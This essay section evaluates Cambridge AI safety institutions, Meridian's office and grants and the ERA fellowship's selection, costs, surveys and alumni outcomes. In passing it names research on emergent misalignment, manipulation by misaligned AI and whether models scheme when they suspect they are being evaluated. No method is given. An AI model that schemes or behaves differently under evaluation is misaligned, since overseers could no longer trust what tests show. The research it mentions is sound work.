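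### How EA Cambridge became Meridian

The office seems to have been called Meridian before the organisation was. Erlebach was calling it the Meridian Office in July 2023, ten months before the company behind EA Cambridge became Meridian Impact. The renamed organisation kept its old interests. It had a large AI safety community, but its members also worked on biosecurity, global health, animal welfare, the long-term future and progress studies (the study of why societies advance). Members could attend pizza socials, "Lightning Lunches", trivia nights and AI role-playing games. Meridian was also considering an incubator for new projects and a research programme on subjects such as energy.

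The office had 30 desks, too few for all the members at once. It was on the second floor with no lift, and the Cambridge AI Safety Hub warned job applicants that it would struggle to accommodate anyone with limited mobility.

Open Philanthropy awarded Meridian £717,807 over three years, or about £239,000 a year, for events, programmes, office costs and salaries (*Meridian — Operating Costs*, 2024). It updated the figure in December 2024. Meridian also gives CAISH operational support, and CAISH can sponsor visas for the people it hires.

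Meridian also sometimes receives money for research. Good Ventures records a $396,000 grant to Meridian for Daniel Tan and his collaborators to extend a paper on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave on one narrow task makes it misbehave on unrelated ones. The $396,000 is more than Meridian's own grant provides in a year.

### Visitors

In April 2025 Meridian and CAISH invited about 30 researchers to Cambridge for a week of writing grant proposals. The organisers wanted people who had finished a programme such as MATS, MARS or ERA and had no obvious next step, as well as established researchers moving into the field. Meridian planned two days of introductions, including "speed cofounder matching". Participants would then form teams, learn to write proposals, present them for criticism and finish them by the seventh day. The organisers timed the week for the 15 April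 deadline of a $40 million research programme run by Open Philanthropy, which was also Meridian's main funder. Anyone who won a grant could come back and work at Meridian.

Ryan Kidd of MATS doubted that these people needed help with proposals. He said that, on average, 81% of the MATS alumni who applied to its extension had won outside funding or equivalent contract work. He thought most would gain more from 6–12 month programmes with mentorship and job security. Olivia, replying for Meridian, agreed that a week could not match those and called the first version "a bit of an experiment". She said others had told Meridian that help with proposals would be useful, but admitted that they might not be typical.

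Meridian's later plans were closer to what Kidd had recommended. By early 2026 Meridian was offering residencies of 3–12 months with a desk and light research management. The proposal-writing week continued separately, as a way into the residencies. *AI Safety Research Accelerator* also lists *fiscal sponsorship* as a benefit, meaning that Meridian would receive and administer grants for people who had no university or nonprofit to do it for them.

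### Does the building matter?

Cambridge's atmosphere attracted some people. Harrison, a Canadian, enjoyed being around people devoted to doing good and liked having London an hour away by train. Harrison wrote that Cambridge was intellectually intense, but "without the sometimes-intimidating 'deep-rationalist' feel of Berkeley". (The rationalists are a community devoted to reasoning better, with strong links to AI safety in Berkeley.) In a footnote, Harrison conceded that this sounded too accusatory and suggested "gentle intensity" instead. Harrison was trying to recruit a colleague at the time, so the praise is unsurprising. But if Berkeley does put off some able researchers, a second hub could attract them. Asking visitors where else they had considered going would help to settle whether this happens.

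The fourth premise of the case for a hub is that people work better in the same building. MARS offers some indirect evidence for this. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) considered SPAR the most similar programme in format and applicants, the main difference being that MARS included a week in person. Mentors and participants in earlier rounds mostly thought the week had given their projects momentum. CAISH could check this fairly easily by comparing how many projects each programme finishes, although people willing to travel for a week may be keener to begin with.

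The papers also support the value of meeting in person. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* thanks Meridian for making in-person collaboration easier, and *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* describes its team's sprints and time in the Berkeley offices as valuable. But a sprint needs a room for only a week, and the 2026 round was held in Oxford. The main evidence for the permanent office is visitors' own belief that they got more done there.

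Meridian saves CAISH the cost of hiring a room. Organisers of small groups would generally prefer to teach in person, but that cost can make it impractical, according to *Your group needs all the help it can get (FBB #1)*. The strongest case for Meridian may be administrative, though. Independent researchers need someone to receive their grants, and those from abroad may need help with a visa, although an office in another city could do the same paperwork.

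## The ERA fellowship

In December 2022, the summer fellowship's organisers separated it from CERI and set up a nonprofit project, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), to run it. They kept open the possibility of moving it to another city, which would have been easier than moving any other part of the Cambridge scene.

ERA said it changed its name mainly because the old one caused confusion. Stanford had a SERI, Switzerland had a CHERI, and there were also a BERI and a LERI, so the organisers kept having to explain which one they were. They also hoped that a new name would attract different applicants. One reader would have preferred to keep "Cambridge" for its prestige, which the reader said effective altruists "tend to underrate". The organisers replied that they might one day run a similar programme elsewhere, and that this freedom was worth more than the city's name. They still used "Cambridge"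 in the name of the 2023 programme, the ERA Cambridge Fellowship, and the 2027 programme, also in Cambridge, is called the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship.

### The 2023 programme

The founder, Nandini Shiralkar, then a student at Trinity, cared more about building a community and making the fellows better researchers than about publication, according to Trinity College's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023).

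ERA's *Hiring Retrospective* (2023) reports 631 applications from 556 people, with nearly half the applications for AI governance or technical AI safety. Research managers interviewed 80 candidates for about half an hour each, asking everyone in a given subject the same questions. They ranked candidates by weighting the written form and the interview five to three, and accepted 31 people, though ERA had expected to take about 20. ERA could not house everyone it wanted, so it let some take part remotely.

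ERA (2023) paid fellows about £4,800 for the eight weeks, a rate of £31,200 a year. Those who came to Cambridge also got free accommodation and travel, and free food at the office. Rethink Priorities was ERA's fiscal sponsor, which explains its part in the hiring.

Each fellow had two advisers. A research manager on ERA's staff helped the fellow refine the project before the summer and find a mentor, then met them every week to discuss the work and their plans for after the fellowship. The mentor was usually a more senior researcher from another organisation who knew the subject well. By the end of the first week, fellows had to submit an abstract and explain how their project would help to reduce existential risk. They then had seven weeks to finish, which is enough for a report or a first experiment but not much more. They presented their progress in week five, and in week eight they handed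 in their work and took part in a symposium.

ERA also held 34 speaker events. Fellows rated the two-day opening workshop highly, and CSER researchers gave six of its eight talks, so ERA benefited from having CSER nearby, at least for this workshop. But many of the summer's events were remote, and ERA thought it could open similar ones to a much wider audience at almost no cost.

### The application form

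When ERA was announced, one reader complained about the time it took to apply. CERI had received about 650 applications for 24 places in 2022, and the reader remembered the form as very long. The reader suggested a shorter first round. If the weakest fifth of applicants, about 130 people, each spent 20 minutes instead of an hour, they would save about 87 hours in total. The reader also thought it was a waste not to give feedback to people who had narrowly missed a place.

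A successful applicant disagreed, saying that writing a proposal had sharpened some vague ideas and would have been worth the time even if CERI had rejected the application. ERA replied that the form was deliberately long, to help people explore the field and organise their thoughts, and that several applicants had said they learned something from it.

After the 2023 round, ERA conceded that telling applicants to spend no more than two hours on the form had been unrealistic and a mistake. The 17 fellows who answered a follow-up survey had spent 6.8 hours on average, and one had spent 20. If all 556 applicants for the 31 places had taken the average time, they would have spent about 3,800 hours in total, or two years of full-time work, though rejected applicants may well have spent less. ERA gave feedback only to the roughly 20 people who asked for it. It planned to shorten the form slightly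 and perhaps add a second stage. In 2024 applicants still started with essay questions.

### Why only AI?

The 2023 fellows' projects covered AI, biosecurity, nuclear war, climate change and a miscellaneous category. In 2024 ERA accepted only AI projects, saying it wanted to concentrate on "an increasingly capable emerging technology" (ERA, 2024). Moritz von Knebel, ERA's former research manager for AI governance, pointed out that this description had also fit AI in 2023, and asked what had changed.

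ERA gave two reasons. The first was that Cambridge was strong in AI, with Krueger's lab, the Leverhulme Centre and CAISH all close enough to help it find mentors. The second was that its AI alumni had done well, accounting for four of the six alumni stories it had published. That was poor evidence, because ERA had warned readers not to treat six such stories it published in 2023 as a representative sample.

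Von Knebel accepted neither reason. The institutions had been there for years, and by the same logic CSER's presence was a reason to cover many risks. Von Knebel also thought it unsurprising that more of the AI fellows had found AI jobs. There had been more of them than any other kind of fellow, von Knebel recalled that they were considerably more senior on average, and AI jobs had been multiplying.

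ERA's former research manager for climate change added that Cambridge's real advantage was its mixture of subjects, which many fellows had valued, and that London might suit AI governance better. There had only ever been seven climate fellows, five of them the previous summer, and only three of those five had been free to take a job for more than three months. In another non-AI subject, 75% of the 2022 fellows now had jobs or doctoral offers in AI risk, which seemed about as good as the AI fellows' record.

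The same critic then argued for the switch on better grounds than ERA had, saying that junior people can get jobs in AI safety much more easily than in some other areas of existential risk. But if jobs are plentiful, a fellow might have found one without ERA, and the critic knew of a few rejected applicants who had done something like that. Fellows in other subjects often arrived with less background in existential risk, so the summer may have changed their plans more. The critic thought the switch was probably right, but without much confidence.

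### New tracks and longer stays

ERA now divides the AI fellowship into three tracks. The examples below are projects that ERA lists for its 2024 fellows.

| Track | Subjects | A 2024 project |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | Testing for dangerous abilities, understanding how models work inside, and keeping control of them | Whether language models scheme when they get hints that someone is evaluating them |
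| AI governance | Regulation, international cooperation and the internal rules of AI companies | The best level of punitive damages if AI developers must carry insurance |
| Technical AI governance | Tools for checking and enforcing rules, such as audits, technical standards and hardware that helps to verify compliance | How to secure AI data centres against attacks by states |

ERA brought back biosecurity in January 2026, but only for biological risks that AI might increase. *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* offered £5,250 for eight weeks' work, in partnership with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub. EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub* advertised a second round for that summer. ERA still does not list nuclear war or climate change among its focus areas.

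The AI fellowship has also become longer, returning to the ten weeks of CERI's 2022 fellowship. C2D3's *ERA*, a notice on a University of Cambridge website, gives that length for summer 2026, and ERA (2026) set the same length for January to March 2027.

The grants have grown with the programme. Open Philanthropy awarded CERI $509,543 for its summer programme in March 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship*, updated in April 2025, lists the January 2023 grant as £661,720. For the first AI-only summer, *Existential Risk Alliance Cambridge AI Fellowship* lists £809,000, although the dollar equivalent it gives, $832,814, is too low for that sum. *ERA AI Fellowships 2025* lists £1,876,458 for two fellowship programmes and a conference on technical AI governance.

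If the 2023 grant paid for that summer alone, it came to about £21,000 per fellow, of which less than a quarter was salary. Most of the cost of a short stay is therefore housing, staff, travel and events. Whether that is good value depends on whether such a stay moves people into the field, which is the third premise of the case for a hub.

### What the 2022 fellows said

In 2022 the programmes at Stanford, in Switzerland and in Cambridge asked their combined 78 fellows the same questions at the beginning, middle and end of the summer. At least one survey was answered by 68 fellows and the last by 50, but only 25 of those 50 could be matched to an answer from the beginning. Fellows had made up their own anonymous codes, and many had skipped a survey. The person who analysed the results had helped design CERI's application process but had not helped run the fellowship.

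At the start of the fellowship, fellows on average gave themselves about an 80% chance of spending at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. That figure had not measurably risen by the end, possibly because it was already high.

The Swiss fellows were less committed initially, and their answers moved more, in both directions. Their programme had about 80 applicants, and one of its organisers said it had deliberately taken some people who were new to the subject because the programme might make more difference to them. A separate fellowship in Chicago, where about two-thirds of the fellows were newcomers, reported a dramatic increase in how important they thought the work was. Cambridge chose 24 fellows from 650 applicants, so it probably ended up with those who least needed persuading.

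The fellowship could still help fellows in other ways, most obviously by teaching them to do research. Fellows rated their gain in research skills at 5.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 5 meant what they would expect from an academic internship of the same length. They also named learning to do research among the most valuable parts of the summer. But on average they felt no more comfortable about taking on a research project of a year or more, since many had become slightly more comfortable while a few had become much less comfortable.

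Readers of the results offered several explanations. Most fellows may already have been comfortable with research. They may have improved while also discovering how hard research is, in which case comfort is a bad measure of skill. Or they may not have improved much, but preferred to believe they had. Comfort with running an entrepreneurial project, which the programmes did not mainly teach, rose more than comfort with research, so even the small gains may only reflect young people getting more confident over a summer. Nobody could tell from the fellows' answers alone which explanation was right, but asking their mentors would have been an easy way to start.

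The clearest difference between remote and in-person fellows was in contacts. At the end of the summer, fully remote fellows felt comfortable asking a career favour of about four other fellows, compared with about ten for those who had met in person. They expected to stay in touch with two, compared with about five. Fellows who had spent only part of the programme together did nearly as well as those who had spent all of it together, which suggests that meeting in person helps but that ten weeks in the same building may not be necessary. The remote fellows were mostly at Stanford, so differences between the programmes may also have contributed.

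Asked what they would have done without a place, fellows most often named an internship outside the field, research or study on their own, nothing related to their careers, or another job in effective altruism. So the programmes changed what many of them did over the summer. The survey does not show whether they changed anyone's career, because it did not follow fellows after the summer or include rejected applicants.

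### Where the alumni went

ERA's feedback from 2023 also suggests that fellows learned more about the subject than about how to research it. ERA reported average satisfaction of 8.4 out of 10 with the knowledge fellows gained and 7.1 with their research skills. It admitted that its training in research methods had been rather unsuccessful, and that most of the networking events it planned had not happened, partly because August is a bad month for them. ERA did not say how many people answered, and it suspected that the first and last weeks had influenced fellows' answers. The satisfaction scores also don't measure whether the fellowship affected fellows' careers.

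ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 former fellows and where they work, out of more than 200 people ERA says it has supported. The employers include the UK AI Security Institute, RAND and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models. But some of these fellows were already at the listed organisation, or about to join it, before ERA could have had much influence. ERA's page on the 2024 fellows describes Alejandro Ortega as about to start a placement at Apollo, and Jai Patel as already working with the UK institute's safeguards team. *Alumni outcomes* lists Carson Ezell under Harvard University, where he was an undergraduate during his fellowship.

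The page also quotes 12 fellows. One of them, Iyngkarran Kumar, thought it "highly likely" that he would not have his current job without ERA, and he was in a better position than most to judge. But according to ERA, he had already spent much of two years studying AI risk, organised a reading group at Durham and written his dissertation on neural network interpretability. ERA may have changed which job he got more than whether he entered the field.

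Christopher Clay studied a much larger group for *Where do AI Safety fellows go?*, using the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including 84 from ERA. Of the ERA fellows, 25 (29.8%) had done another fellowship before or after ERA. Seventeen (20.2%) had done one afterwards, a rate nearly twice the 11.1% average for all nine programmes. Clay called ERA a "feeder" fellowship. He found 13 direct moves in either direction between ERA and GovAI, an AI governance research centre, and six between ERA and MATS.

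Clay did not think it very efficient for people to do one fellowship after another. One reader compared it to students taking several internships before they graduate, which seems fair, especially for a programme that accepts undergraduates. But for about a fifth of these ERA alumni, one short stay led to another, so eight weeks was often not enough to get a permanent job. Another reader wondered how many people return for the money rather than the mentorship. If many do, a grant might serve them just as well.

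Clay could find only alumni who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, which he estimates is a third to a half of the total. People who have left AI safety have less reason to mention it, so the data probably overstate alumni's commitment to the field. A few very senior people may also have removed it from their profiles.

Clay also estimated that around 80% of alumni across the nine programmes were still working in AI safety, though he had produced the figure quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counted. In 2023 ERA had used personal contacts and rough internet searches to estimate that about 80% of its own alumni were still working on existential risk. The 2022 fellows had already put their chance of such a career at 80% at the start of their summer. The match is partly luck, since the figures cover different people and the fellows were estimating five years of a career rather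 than a current job. Still, 80% is about what one would expect if the fellowships had changed nobody's plans.

ERA could still compare its fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. In 2023 it interviewed 49 people it did not accept, and it had a score for each. With numbers this small, ERA could reliably detect only a difference of about 30 percentage points or more in the share of each group now working in the field, so combining several years would help.

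ERA could also ask applicants about their alternatives. It decided against this in 2023 because applicants might understate their other options to get a place, though it recognised that favouring those with no good alternative might increase its impact. Asking after offers had gone out would have avoided this problem.
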